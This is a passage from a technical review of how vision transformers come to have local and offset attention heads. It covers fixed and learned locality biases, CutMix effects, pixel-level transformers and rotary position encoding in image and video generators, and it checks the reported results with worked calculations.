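512 channels have room for 56 independent pictures with a 3 × 3 kernel and 20 with a 5 × 5 kernel. Zheng and colleagues observe that deep networks have far fewer independent channels than their width allows. They measure this by stable rank, which largely ignores weak components, but their proof depends on the exact rank. If one component is ten times as strong as each of 511 others, the stable rank is about 6 and the exact rank is 512. The redundancy must also follow the same pattern in every image, because the same mixing matrix is applied to all of them. The argument therefore explains why fixed filters can come close to learned ones, but it doesn't guarantee a match.

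An attention layer does not depend on existing redundancy, because its value matrices can copy the same component into several heads. But eight heads supply at most 8 of the 25 different shifts in a 5 × 5 kernel, so the proposition does not cover the transformers in the experiments.

Further tests with ConvMixer on CIFAR-10 suggest that this matters little in practice. With fixed and very sharp filters, accuracy was 91.6% when each of the 512 channels had its own filter, 91.8% with 8 different filters and 90.0% with only 2. Zheng and colleagues think the dataset may be too easy to need complicated filters, and that depth and the nonlinear steps between layers may make up for missing shifts.

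The sharpness of the filters mattered more than their number. Replacing the impulses with Gaussian bumps of standard deviation 10, which are almost flat within a small kernel, lowered accuracy to 83.4%, even with 512 filters. By Lemma 3, combining such similar bumps into exact filters requires very large output weights, which training is unlikely to produce.

### LookHere: heads that face in one direction

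Starting weights leave the finished network free to abandon locality. Fuller, Kyrollos and colleagues (2024), in *LookHere*, instead gave heads permanent directions. In a ViT-Base, eight of the 12 heads in each layer face left, right, up, down or along one of the diagonals, and four see the whole image. A patch outside a head's field of view gets no attention. Inside the field, the score falls with distance:

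score = s(q, k) − m‖δ‖

The number m is fixed before training. By default it includes a factor that decreases from 1.5 in the first layer to 0.5 in the last. Fuller and colleagues tested fields of 180, 90 and 45 degrees, and used no position vectors. Every query can attend to the class token, so a right-facing head can still place its attention weight there when the query is at the right-hand edge.

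A directed head is not necessarily an offset head, because the linear penalty is much weaker than the quadratic one in the ConViT. With m = 1.5, a patch five steps away scores 6 points lower than an adjacent one, and with m = 0.5 only 2 points lower. Content can overcome such differences, and Fuller and colleagues note that a model can learn larger content scores to outweigh the penalty. Training can therefore change how far a head attends along its direction, but it cannot reverse that direction.

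Fuller and colleagues wanted ViTs to handle larger images than they were trained on. They suspected that heads learn rules such as attending to the area above the query, and that these rules fail when a larger grid brings new or altered position vectors. This is a plausible weakness of learned offset heads in ordinary ViTs, which must compute their shifts from position vectors. A mask that depends only on the shift works on a grid of any size.

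The LookHere paper compared three versions of its method with seven other position encodings by training ViT-Base models on ImageNet for 150 epochs. It tried eight training settings for each, which makes the comparison fairer than most. At the training size of 224 pixels, LookHere improved classification by an average of 1.6%. At 1,024 pixels, where the grid grows from 14 × 14 to 64 × 64 patches, it beat rotary encoding, the best previous method, by 21.7%. The versions with narrower fields of view did best at this size. Locality and direction thus helped mainly with generalisation to image sizes not used in training.

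In their ablations, removing the distance penalty harmed performance on larger images, as did making it grow with the square or the square root of the distance. The exact strength of the penalty hardly mattered. The directional masks were crucial, although many arrangements of directions worked about equally well.

This does not prove that vision transformers need directed heads. Without the masks, LookHere has only a distance penalty, which is the same to the left as to the right, and it has no position vectors, so the network loses all information about direction. An ablation that removed the masks but restored the position vectors would show whether fixed directions work better than learned ones.

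### A Gaussian bump with a learned size

Hajimiri, Beizaee and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Attending Vision Transformer*, added a softer term. They wanted better image segmentation, which assigns a label to every pixel, from models trained only to classify whole images. In their LocAtViT, the score of a patch at shift δ = (δ₁, δ₂) is

score = s(q, k) + c · exp(−δ₁²/2w₁² − δ₂²/2w₂²)

The network computes the height c and the widths w₁ and w₂ from the query, so they differ between patches and between images.

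The formula looks like the quadratic encoding, but its Gaussian term levels off at zero as distance grows, while the quadratic score falls without limit. A content score c points higher can therefore make up for any distance. If all content scores are equal on a 14 × 14 grid, c is 3 and both widths are 1, the 3 × 3 block around a central query gets about 23% of the attention. A quadratic head of the same width, with α = 0.5, would give it 78%.

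The term is also weak at the start of training. If the query's contribution is near zero, c is about 0.69, which gives the query patch only twice the weight of a distant one. Training has to strengthen the bump before it has much effect. It can also shrink the bump towards nothing, but it cannot move the centre away from the query patch.

An ordinary ViT classifies from the class token alone, so the final patch vectors get no direct training signal. In a second change, unrelated to distance, Hajimiri and colleagues added an attention step without parameters before the classifier so that the patches contribute to the prediction. To measure segmentation, they trained a small classifier on the frozen patch vectors and scored the overlap between predicted and true regions in ADE20K, a dataset of labelled scenes.

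| Model | ADE20K, Tiny | ImageNet, Tiny | ADE20K, Base | ImageNet, Base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 17.3% | 72.4% | 28.4% | 81.0% |
| With the Gaussian term | 19.0% | 73.2% | 30.3% | 82.0% |
| With the final attention step | 21.6% | 73.7% | 29.9% | 82.2% |
| With both (LocAtViT) | 23.5% | 73.9% | 32.6% | 82.3% |

With the final attention step in place, the Gaussian term added only 0.1 to 0.2 points on ImageNet, but 1.9 to 2.8 points on ADE20K. A local bias therefore seems to help this network mainly on tasks that need local detail. On smaller datasets, the two changes together improved classification by 3.5 to 5.3 points on mini-ImageNet (100 classes with 500 training images each) and by 4.8 to 6.6 points on CIFAR-100.

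Much of the benefit on mini-ImageNet came from learning the size of the bump. The full Tiny model scored 78.5%. With the same fixed width everywhere, it scored between 75.2% and 76.4%, close to the 74.9% of an ordinary ViT. Fixing the height at 1 gave 76.3%. Using one width for both axes made almost no difference. Hajimiri and colleagues also tried two other functions of distance, which did about as well on ImageNet but worse on ADE20K. With one of them, an inverse-distance function, the Base model scored 28.4%, below the 29.9% it scored without any local term.

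In another ablation, LocAtViT-Base scored 82.2% on ImageNet without position vectors, 0.1 points less than with them. Without these vectors, no head in the network can have a fixed offset to one side. If a head always attended to the right-hand neighbour, mirroring the arrangement of the patches, but not the patches themselves, would leave every content score and distance the same. The head would then attend to the same patch, now on the left, which contradicts the assumption. The same holds for shifts up and down. A ViT-Base can evidently classify ImageNet well without offset heads, apart from heads fixed on the query patch, although Walmer and colleagues called offset heads fundamentally necessary for ViTs. Segmentation dropped more, from 32.6% to 29.7%, but the network had lost absolute position as well as direction.

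A local start does not bring the same benefit for segmentation. In the same evaluation, a ConViT-Base scored 82.3% on ImageNet but only 23.1% on ADE20K, below the ordinary ViT's score. Its later layers attend mostly by content, so its initial locality may have had little effect on the final patch vectors. However, Hajimiri and colleagues used published ConViT weights, and differences in training may explain some of the gap.

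### What training can undo

The methods differ in how much of the initial or added pattern training can remove.

| Method | Pattern at the start | What training cannot remove |
|---|---|---|
| *Transformed CNNs* | Nine blurred shifts with trained filters | Nothing in the converted layers |
| Mimetic start | Every head centred on the query patch | Nothing |
| Single-shift start | One random shift per head | Nothing |
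| LocAtViT | A weak bump at the query patch | The bump's position, though its height can shrink towards zero |
| LookHere | A direction and a distance penalty | The direction, and a penalty that content can outweigh |

None of the five imposes locality as strictly as a convolution does, because even a LookHere head can attend to the far edge of the image in its own direction.

*Convolutional Initialization for Data-Efficient Vision Transformers* compares networks whose initial attention pattern training could change with networks that kept the same pattern fixed. The attention maps depended only on query and key tables, not on image content or position vectors, and these tables were either trained or frozen. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10 without augmentation.

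| Starting attention | Trained | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0% | 61.8% |
| Mimetic | 73.5% | 61.2% |
| Single-shift | 75.0% | 77.8% |

Training the attention maps raised the first two networks' accuracy on new images by more than 11 points but lowered the single-shift network's by 2.9. That network could have kept its shifts, so training must have changed at least some of its attention maps for the worse. Zheng and colleagues suggest that long-range relations are hard to learn without content in the attention scores. Overfitting is another likely explanation, since training used 50,000 images and no augmentation, but they do not report the training accuracy that would confirm it.

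On small datasets, good shifts can therefore help more when training cannot alter them, which suggests that their main benefit is generalisation. The result does not apply directly to ordinary attention, where fixed maps would also prevent a head from responding to content. Trockman and Kolter's comparison with GPSA is closer to ordinary attention. On CIFAR-10, their ViT-Tiny with a mimetic start scored 91.4%, against 90.8% for the same network with four-head GPSA layers and 90.0% with eight heads. Giving GPSA the negative value pattern raised the four-head version to 91.2%. A separate map for position was therefore unnecessary in this setting, and so were distinct starting shifts, because the mimetic heads all began at (0, 0).

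## 2022 to 2026: when training alone makes heads local, and when locality is not needed

Any locality in an ordinary ViT's heads comes from training, even though the usual objective rewards only correct labels. In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li (2022) proved that a simplified network learns during training which patches belong together.

### Learning groups of patches

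In their data model, each image has D patches that fall into groups of C. The grouping is the same for every image, but the network starts with no information about it. One feature, a vector w*, carries the label y, which is +1 or −1. Three rules generate an image:

1. A randomly chosen group is the signal group, and every patch in it contains y times w*.
2. Every patch outside the signal group contains +w* with probability q/2, −w* with probability q/2, and otherwise no feature.
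3. Every patch also contains random noise at right angles to w*.

The label is therefore the sign that fills an entire group. It may not be the most common sign in the image, because the features outside the signal group outnumber those inside it. For example, an image might have 16 patches in four groups of four, with four +1s in the signal group and two −1s in each of the others. The correct label is +1, but the features add up to −2. Jelassi and colleagues proved that any model based on a single weighted sum of the patches gets at least one image in eight wrong.

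Their network has one attention layer with one head. Its attention depends only on position, through a score A(q, k) for each pair of positions, and training adjusts the scores between different positions. A learned vector v detects the feature in each patch, and the sign of the output is the predicted label:

F(X) = Σq φ( D Σk a(q, k) v · X(k) ), where φ(x) = x^p + νx

Here a(q, k) is the softmax of the scores, p is odd and at least 3, and ν is small. Attending by group helps because of the power p. With p = 3 and even attention to all 16 patches, every position in the example receives a total of −2, so the output is negative. If each position attends evenly to its own group, the four positions in the signal group receive +4 and the other 12 receive −2. Ignoring a constant factor and the small linear term, the output is then 4 × 64 − 12 × 8 = 160, which has the correct sign.

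The main theorem is that gradient descent finds this kind of solution. With high probability, each position's C highest scores go to the C members of its group, and the error on new images tends to zero as the problem grows. The number of training images must be polynomial in d, the length of a patch vector. The other assumptions are that d is polynomial in D, C grows only like a power of log d, the noise has variance 1/d, and the learning rate and random starting values are small.

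The proof first assumes unlimited data, where symmetry reduces training to three numbers: the strength of v along w*, the score for pairs within a group, and the score for pairs from different groups. At first v grows and attention barely changes, so the network is little better than a weighted sum. The within-group score then rises much faster than the between-group score, because patches in the signal group always agree, while patches from different groups agree only by chance. Once patches attend more to their own group, v grows again and the error falls.

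Jelassi and colleagues also proved that another one-layer transformer classifies the same data almost perfectly, even though the highest position scores for each patch fall entirely outside its group. They then trained a one-layer ViT on patches of pure Gaussian noise, with labels from a small convolutional network. The ViT reached a low test error, but its position vectors did not match the pattern of the convolution. Labels produced by a convolution are therefore not enough for training to recover local structure. In the theorem, the information about the groups comes from the images, where patches in the signal group share a feature.

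The learned groups still help when the feature changes. If a network keeps its trained attention and learns only a new v, the number of examples it needs grows as a power of log D, whereas for any method without knowledge of the groups it grows as a power of D.

### Why groups are not shifts

The members of a group need not be neighbours. Jelassi and colleagues cut CIFAR-100 images into square blocks and rearranged the blocks in the same way in every image. With small blocks, two convolutional networks generalised poorly, while a ViT with 2 × 2 patches was as accurate as before. This is expected from its architecture, because moving whole patches only relabels positions whose vectors start at random. The similarities between the trained position vectors are more informative. They looked scattered on the rearranged grid but formed local patterns once the researchers undid the rearrangement,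 so the ViT had learned from the images which patches were originally close together.

Even when the groups are compact blocks, the attention in the theorem differs from that of an offset head. In a 2 × 2 group, the top-left patch attends to the patch on its right, at shift (0, 1), while the top-right patch attends to the patch on its left, at shift (0, −1). Two adjacent patches on opposite sides of a group boundary do not favour each other, and they favour different neighbours. This resembles the fixed windows of the Swin Transformer more than a convolution. The theorem explains how training can find related patches, but not why a head would use the same shift at every query position. A likely reason is that the same local patterns appear in many places in photographs and in random crops of them. The theorem's data model does not include this repetition.

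Position-only attention also worked fairly well in a full network. On ImageNet, a ViT-Tiny whose attention maps were the same for every image reached 68.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for an ordinary one, so content attention added about 3 points. The fixed maps were not necessarily local and did not necessarily have constant shifts, because each query position could have its own pattern.

### Labels, matching views and missing patches

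The training objective affects which layers have local heads. *Revealing the Dark Secrets of Masked Image Modeling* (Xie, Geng and colleagues, 2022) compared three ViT-Base models: DeiT, trained on labels; MoCo v3, trained by contrastive learning to match altered views of an image; and SimMIM, trained to predict the pixels of hidden patches. In DeiT and MoCo v3, the lower layers had local heads, but attention distances increased with depth, and the heads' attention maps became nearly identical in the last three layers. SimMIM had a mixture of local and global heads in every layer. Its average attention distance stayed about as low as in DeiT's lower layers and fell slightly with depth.

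Xie and colleagues varied the difficulty of the hidden-patch task by changing how much of the image they hid, and measured the average distance from a hidden pixel to the nearest visible one. Networks trained with a distance of 10 to 20 pixels tended to be the most accurate after fine-tuning (further training on a labelled task), and their attention was also relatively local. But the experiment used a Swin Transformer, which already confines attention to windows, and it does not show that locality caused the accuracy.

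Park, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Vision Transformers Learn?*, found the same difference in attention distance between MoCo v3 and SimMIM. They also measured how much a head's attention depends on the query position. If q is a randomly chosen query position and k is a key position drawn according to the attention weights, their measure is

NMI = I(q, k) / √(H(q) H(k))

where I is the mutual information between the two positions and H is entropy. A head with the same attention map for every query scores 0, and one that gives each query its own separate target scores 1. In MoCo v3's later layers the score was far lower than in SimMIM's, and two distant queries produced almost identical maps that outlined the main object.

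Unlike attention distance and entropy, this measure distinguishes a head that always attends to the same patch from one that attends at a long, fixed offset, so a low score rules out a sharp offset head. A high score isn't enough to identify one, because heads that attend only to the query patch or pair up patches by content also score 1. The late heads of the contrastive model are therefore unlikely to be offset heads. Those of SimMIM might be, but Park and colleagues describe its attention as focused on nearby and similar patches, which suggests that content plays a part.

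When Park and colleagues restricted attention to local areas, accuracy rose after fine-tuning but fell in linear probing, which trains only a linear classifier on frozen features. *A Theoretical Analysis of Self-Supervised Learning for Vision Transformers* (2024) gives a theoretical counterpart to these observations. In its analysis, masked training learns diverse attention patterns, while contrastive training collapses to global ones.

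The objective seems to matter less for whether offset heads form, because Walmer and colleagues found them in all six of their models, including two trained on missing patches. They formed even in MAE, which hides about three quarters of the patches during pre-training and processes only the rest in its encoder. For a head fixed on the right-hand neighbour, that patch would be missing about three times out of four.

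### Tests on MAE and DINOv3 in 2026

In *Growing to See*, Karimi Mamaghan, Kapl and colleagues (2026) showed that local attention can move to different layers even when the architecture, images and objective stay the same. They trained 24-layer MAE and DINOv3 models on ImageNet, either at full depth throughout or by starting with four layers and adding copies of four existing layers at each step. DINOv3 is a 2025 model that learns from its own earlier outputs instead of labels.

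In the DINOv3 trained at full depth, attention was most local around layer 11, almost halfway through the network. In the grown versions, it was most local around layers 3 to 6, then became broader and less dependent on the query. In the grown MAE, the pattern repeated every four layers, with the first layer in each group attending broadly and the third attending most locally. This cycle remained after ten times as much training, most of it at full depth, although the copied weights became less similar.

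The cycle in MAE resembles the effect of a local initialisation, because the network kept a pattern that its early construction had introduced. Growth raised linear-probing accuracy from 60.3% to 63.6% for MAE and from 83.4% to 83.7% for DINOv3, but this doesn't show that the new arrangement of local layers caused the gains. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues measured distance, entropy and NMI, none of which identifies a constant shift.

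Training can also give heads spatial roles that do not depend on the query's position. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (Nozawa, Lin and Ng, 2026) adds two terms to DINOv2's training objective. One selects the last-layer heads that attend most to a random box and trains their output to match the network's output for that box alone. The other does the same for the area outside the box. With the first term, different heads came to attend to different parts of the image, whereas most heads in the standard model attended mainly to the centre. Together, the two terms raised the overlap score for separating objects from background from 63.7% to 67.3%, but made classification slightly worse. These heads attend to particular places in the image rather than at particular shifts from the query, and the measurements concern the class token, which has no position from which to measure a shift.

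### CutMix and the head that attends to its own patch

Santiago Toledo and Martínez traced the extreme locality in their small ViT to CutMix by varying only the training protocol. The network had 2.4 million parameters, eight layers and eight heads per layer. Their stronger protocol added CutMix, AutoAugment (a set of colour and geometric changes) and label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability to the wrong classes. They tested all eight combinations of these three techniques on CIFAR-100.

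On their 8 × 8 grid, the nearest other patch is at a distance of 1/(7√2), or about 0.101, of the grid's diagonal. If a head puts an average share w of its attention on the query patch, its mean distance D must satisfy

D ≥ 0.101 (1 − w), so w ≥ 1 − D/0.101

The last column of the table applies this bound to the head with the lowest distance in each network.

| CutMix | AutoAugment | Label smoothing | Test accuracy | Lowest distance | Minimum share on the query patch |
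|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 48.5% | 0.316 | no bound |
| No | No | Yes | 49.2% | 0.315 | no bound |
| No | Yes | No | 55.2% | 0.254 | no bound |
| No | Yes | Yes | 55.6% | 0.210 | no bound |
| Yes | No | No | 55.1% | 0.021 | 79% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 55.1% | 0.024 | 76% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 60.3% | 0.009 | 91% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 63.4% | 0.008 | 92% |

The lowest distance was at most 0.024 with CutMix and at least 0.210 without it. Santiago Toledo and Martínez concluded that CutMix alone induces locality. They described the head with a distance of 0.008 as attending to "a few immediately adjacent patches", but the bound rules this out, because at least 92% of the head's attention to patches stays on the query patch. The head's normalised entropy of 0.047 also suggests that most of this attention stays there. If every query split its attention between itself and one other patch,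 that entropy would mean about 95% on itself.

This is therefore an offset head with a shift of zero. The query patch's true share of attention could be much smaller, because the distances exclude attention to the class token. A head with 90% of its attention on the class token and 9.2% on the query patch would appear to give the query patch 92%.

Their explanation is that CutMix forces the network to classify from part of an image, so early layers learn to extract local information. A zero-shift head fits a different explanation at least as well. After CutMix pastes in a rectangle from another picture, a patch's neighbours may belong to a different image, and the patch avoids mixing the two by attending to itself. Other heads in the first layer also had low distances and may attend to real neighbours.

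The effect was much smaller on the other datasets. With the full protocol, the lowest distance fell from 0.317 to 0.199 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.301 to 0.244 on Tiny ImageNet, compared with about 0.42 for a head that attends evenly to the whole grid. The CIFAR-10 network, trained with CutMix, was barely more local than the CIFAR-100 network trained with AutoAugment and label smoothing but no CutMix. Each result comes from a single training run, and training stopped when validation accuracy stopped improving, so the length of training may also have differed between protocols.

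Accuracy did not depend on having a zero-shift head. Adding only AutoAugment to the plain protocol raised accuracy by 6.7 points and adding only CutMix raised it by 6.6, but only CutMix produced a zero-shift head. AutoAugment may also have reduced distance somewhat, since the lowest distance fell from 3.1 to 2.5 patch widths.

### Transformers on single pixels

Even without local heads, an ordinary ViT has some imposed locality, because it treats all the pixels in a patch as one unit from the first layer. Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) removed this locality in *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* by making every pixel a separate position. Their network learned its position vectors from random starting values, so nothing in the architecture indicated which pixels were adjacent.

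This network did better than one with patches in every comparison between models of the same size, which suggests that vision does not require built-in locality. On CIFAR-100, a ViT-Small reached 86.4% accuracy with single pixels, compared with 83.7% with 2 × 2 patches. Single pixels also reduced the error in depth estimation, which depends heavily on spatial relationships, from 0.80 to 0.72. The advantage persisted when the networks first learned to fill in missing parts of images, and single positions also improved an image generator.

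The table gives the ImageNet results for images reduced to 28 × 28 pixels. The last column, calculated from the model sizes, gives the approximate number of multiply-add pairs needed to process an image.

| Model | Accuracy, 2 × 2 patches | Accuracy, single pixels | Operations, patches / pixels (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 72.9% | 74.1% | 4.5 / 22 |
| Base | 75.7% | 76.1% | 17 / 78 |
| Large | 75.6% | 76.9% | 61 / 267 |

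The pixel models were 0.4 to 1.3 points more accurate than the patch models but required more than four times as much computation. When models with similar amounts of computation are compared, neither kind is always more accurate. The Base model with patches was 1.6 points more accurate than the Small model with pixels and needed less computation. The Base model with pixels was 0.5 points more accurate than the Large model with patches, and it used about a quarter more computation but far fewer parameters. The results show that a network can do well without patches, but they don't show that patches are a poor use of computation.

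Patches look much better at normal resolution. Nguyen and colleagues' ViT-Base with 16 × 16 patches reached 82.8% on 224 × 224 images. It needed 17 billion operations, about as many as the Base model with 2 × 2 patches on the small images, because both had the same number of positions. A pixel-level ViT-Base would need roughly 3,000 times as many for a 224 × 224 image. When the researchers fixed the number of positions and shrank the image along with the patches, single pixels gave the worst accuracy because the network received only 14 × 14 pixels. They acknowledge how much computation the pixel model needs and present it as a way to investigate locality, not as a practical design.

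Shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, which could reintroduce locality, so Nguyen and colleagues also tried shrinking images by copying single pixels from the original. The accuracy of the Base model with patches fell from 75.7% to 70.5%, while that of the pixel model fell only from 76.1% to 75.6%. The pixel model's classification accuracy therefore depends little on blending. This result does not extend to their image generator, which worked on a compressed version of the image with an eighth of the original width and height, so each position already summarised a neighbourhood.

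The pixel network also keeps weight sharing, since every position uses the same matrices, and another experiment suggests that this matters. Nguyen and colleagues rearranged individual pixels before cutting the image into 16 × 16 patches, using the same rearrangement for every image. Moving nearly all the pixels lowered accuracy from 82.8% to 57.6%, whereas removing the position vectors lowered it only to 81.2%. Jelassi and colleagues had found no loss when they moved whole patches. Scrambling the pixels gives each patch a different arrangement of image locations, so a matrix that detects an edge in one patch is no longer useful in the next. The loss may therefore reflect less useful weight sharing as well as lost locality, as Nguyen and colleagues also suggest.

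The training procedure still contains some information about the grid. The ImageNet recipe included CutMix, which pastes a rectangle of adjacent pixels, and geometric changes that move neighbouring pixels together. These operations can help a network learn which positions are close. One could test how much they help by rearranging the pixels of every image in the same way before augmentation, so that a rectangle or crop would contain pixels from all over the original picture. The images would still provide clues about which positions were originally close, because neighbouring pixels in natural images usually have similar colours.

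Nguyen and colleagues found that the early layers of their trained Base pixel model concentrated on small groups of nearby pixels, more so than the early layers of the model with 2 × 2 patches. Their results are strong evidence that locality does not have to be imposed, but they do not show that a network can do without learning it. Testing that would require preventing early heads from attending locally and measuring the effect on performance.

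Nguyen and colleagues also measured the distance from each query to the centre of its attention map. In the first layer of the pixel network this distance was often large, which they took as a sign of long-range relationships. If the centre is the average position weighted by attention, it cannot be farther from the query than the mean attention distance, so heads with distant centres cannot be local. They may not be offset heads either, because a head that attends evenly to the whole image has its centre in the middle, on average about 0.38 of the image's width from the query.

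## 2024 to 2026: offset heads in models with rotary position encoding

In an ordinary ViT, an offset head in a late layer relies on the information from the position vectors that remains after the earlier layers. Many recent vision models instead use rotary position encoding, which adds nothing to the patch vectors but rotates the queries and keys in every attention layer. The shift between two patches therefore affects each attention score directly, which should make it easier for offset heads to form at any depth.

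### Rotating queries and keys

Rotary encoding comes from language models, where a position is a single number. In *Rotary Position Embedding for Vision Transformer*, Heo, Park and colleagues (2024) compared two ways of extending it to images. The simpler one, called axial, splits each query and key into pairs of numbers and treats each pair as an arrow in a plane. Half the arrows turn with the patch's row and half with its column. An arrow with frequency ω turns by ω radians per step, so one that turns with the row has turned by 5ω in row 5. In the smallest case, given in *Denoising Autoregressive Representation Learning* (2024), a query has four numbers, one pair for each axis.

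A head of width 64 has 16 pairs per axis. Heo and colleagues' frequencies decrease by a constant ratio from 1 to about 0.013 radians per patch. The layer does not rotate the values, so position affects where a head attends but not what it copies from there.

Turning two arrows by the same angle leaves their dot product unchanged, so only the difference between the two rotations matters. Let A be the product of the arrows' lengths, and let φ be the angle by which the query's arrow is ahead of the key's before rotation. After rotation, the pair contributes

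A cos(ωδ − φ)

to the score, where δ is the shift along the pair's axis. The full score is the sum over all pairs, divided by √d.

### How a head picks a shift

A and φ usually vary with what the two patches contain, so the preferred shift varies too. An offset head needs a part of the query and a part of the key that are the same for every patch. A constant term in the query and key maps can supply them, as can any component that all patch vectors share. These constant parts fix A and φ for each pair, and along one axis they give the positional attention

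s(δ) = (1/√d) Σⱼ Aⱼ cos(ωⱼδ − φⱼ)

The cosines generally peak at different shifts. If the head sets φⱼ = ωⱼΔ for every pair, the sum becomes

s(δ) = (1/√d) Σⱼ Aⱼ cos(ωⱼ(δ − Δ))

and all the cosines reach their maximum together at δ = Δ. Heo and colleagues point out that the query and key matrices can absorb such phases, so the model needs no additional parameters. The construction also resembles the one for sine-cosine absolute encodings, except that here the position code takes up no room in the patch vector and does not have to survive from layer to layer.

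Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues (2024), in *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?*, proved that a rotary head in a language model can put an attention weight as close to 1 as desired on either the current token or the previous one. They found one head of each kind in the first layer of Gemma 7B, and both relied mostly on the highest frequencies.

The reason for this reliance is that 1 − cos x is about x²/2 for small x. Close to the peak, the score therefore falls like the quadratic encoding of 2019, with a locality strength of

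α ≈ Σⱼ Aⱼωⱼ² / (2√d)

Each frequency enters as its square, so a pair that turns ten times as fast adds a hundred times as much to α.

This example uses three pairs with frequencies 1, 0.5 and 0.1, each with weight Aⱼ = 1, and omits the division by √d. The table shows how far the score falls below its peak.

| Steps from the peak | Pair with ω = 1 | Pair with ω = 0.5 | Pair with ω = 0.1 | Total fall |
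|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.460 | 0.122 | 0.005 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 1.416 | 0.460 | 0.020 | 1.90 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 1.990 | 0.175 | 2.20 |
| 13 | 0.093 | 0.023 | 0.733 | 0.85 |

The score drops by 0.59 one step from the peak, and the fastest pair accounts for about 78% of this drop. If the weights are ten times larger, the drop is 5.9 and an adjacent patch gets 0.3% as much attention as the target.

The slow pair matters farther away. After 13 steps, the two faster pairs have turned almost back to where they started, and on their own they would lower the score by only 0.12. With the larger weights but without the slow pair, a patch at that distance would get 31% as much attention as the target. The slow pair has turned far enough to reduce this to 0.02%. A sharp offset head therefore needs fast pairs to separate adjacent patches and slower pairs to rule out distant patches where the fast pairs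 line up again.

### Row profiles and column profiles

In the axial version, each pair turns with one axis only. As with Cordonnier and colleagues' learned position vectors, the positional attention is therefore a product:

a(q, k) = row profile(δ₁) × column profile(δ₂)

Each profile sums to one over the grid, excluding attention to the class token. The head can attend to a single diagonal shift such as (1, 1), but not along a diagonal stripe.

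If both profiles put 90% of their weight on the target, the target patch gets 81% of the attention, the rest of its row and column get 18%, and all other patches together get 1%. Heo and colleagues found a related pattern of streaks along a point's row and column when they rebuilt the point from the available frequencies. They argued that axial frequencies cannot handle diagonal directions and proposed a mixed version, in which each pair has a learned frequency for each axis and contributes a term of the form cos(ω₁δ₁ + ω₂δ₂ − φ). This made the rebuilt point sharper. But their reconstruction only adds waves, whereas softmax exponentiates the sum, so an axial head can suppress the streaks by increasing its weights.

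The mixed version was usually slightly more accurate. With a ViT-Base in an object detector, average precision on the COCO dataset was 49.4 with absolute encoding, 50.8 with axial rotations and 51.2 with mixed ones. The main benefit was on image sizes not used in training. On ImageNet, a ViT-Small scored 80.9% with mixed frequencies and 80.4% with absolute encoding at 224 pixels, but 79.1% and 75.4% at 512 pixels. Heo and colleagues also found that attention distance and entropy in the middle layers were higher than with absolute encoding. They did not average attention by shift, so their results do not show whether the models had offset heads.

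### Rotary encoding does not make attention local

Rotary encoding does not by itself make attention local, despite its reputation for favouring nearby positions. Its inventors argued that scores decay with distance, but Barbero and colleagues showed that this depends on the query and key being aligned to begin with. If both are independent random vectors from a normal distribution, the expected score is zero at every distance. A local head in a rotary model therefore has to learn suitable phases and weights, because rotary encoding does not supply a local initialisation as the ConViT does.

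*Phase-Aligned RoPE for Mixed-Resolution Diffusion Transformer* (2025) provides evidence that trained heads change the pattern produced by the rotations alone. It plots attention against distance in the image generator FLUX.1-dev and the video generator Wan, once with only the rotations and once with the trained heads. The heads strengthened some frequencies and weakened others, and in FLUX.1-dev these changes differed between text and images. The curves are averages, so they do not show how any one head's attention varies with distance.

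Some training procedures may discourage fixed shifts. *DINOv3* (Siméoni et al., 2025) presented a family of self-supervised vision models that use rotary encoding. According to *Unlocking Generalization in Polyp Segmentation with DINO Self-Attention "keys"* (2025), DINOv3 places the patches in a box with coordinates from −1 to 1 and randomly rescales the box during training by a factor s between 0.5 and 2. Rescaling multiplies every rotation by s, so a head whose phases select a shift of Δ will peak at Δ/s. A head tuned to the right-hand neighbour would peak two patches away at s = 0.5 and halfway to the neighbour at s = 2. Only a head with a shift of zero would be unaffected. This should make sharp one-patch offsets less useful in DINOv3, unless its heads compensate for the rescaling.

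### Local heads in image and video generators

The clearest offset heads in rotary vision models come from two diffusion models, which generate images or video by removing noise in steps. In *Chimera*, Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the image model FLUX.2 and the video model Wan2.2. They ran each model on six prompts and recorded its attention at three noise levels, which gave 18 settings per model. For 512 randomly chosen query patches, they measured how much of each head's attention went to adjacent patches. An image patch has eight such neighbors, and a video patch has 26 because patches in the adjacent frames also count. The query patch does not count, so a head with a shift of zero cannot score highly.

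The table describes the most local head in each model. Ge and colleagues measure offsets as query minus key, so the signs here are the opposite of theirs.

| | Wan2.2 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Head | Layer 33, head 30 | Layer 46, head 33 |
| Patch grid | 9 frames of 30 × 52 | 64 × 64 |
| Attention to surrounding patches | 99% | 93% |
| Preferred shift | (0, −1), same frame | (0, 1) |
| Queries with their largest weight there | 98.1% | 98.4% |
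| Patches that have a neighbour on that side | 98.1% | 98.4% |

The last two rows match, so the Wan2.2 head attends most to the left-hand neighbour whenever one exists, and the FLUX.2 head does the same with the right-hand neighbour. Similarity between adjacent patches cannot explain this, because the left and right neighbours are about equally similar to the query, so each would receive more attention than the other about half the time. Both heads also remained the most local in their layer in all 18 settings. They fit the definition of an offset head as closely as any published example in a vision model.

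Both heads are in late layers of their models, which have 40 and 56 layers, whereas Yeh and colleagues found their offset heads in the first two layers of a classifier. Diffusion models have to predict a value for every patch, so they may need local detail up to the last layer, like MAE and BEiT. Rotary encoding may also contribute, because it supplies the shift to late layers as directly as to early ones.

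Ge and colleagues then recomputed attention using only some of the rotating pairs. For each model, they took the eight most local heads and averaged the share of attention that went to surrounding patches.

| Pairs kept | Wan2.2 | FLUX.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.967 | 0.926 |
| Fastest third on each axis | 0.944 | 0.190 |
| Slowest third on each axis | 0.002 | not reported |
| Fastest third and unrotated channels | no unrotated channels | 0.776 |

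Wan2.2 uses separate networks for high and low noise. The table gives the results for the low-noise network. In the high-noise network, the fastest third kept 0.934 out of 0.957.

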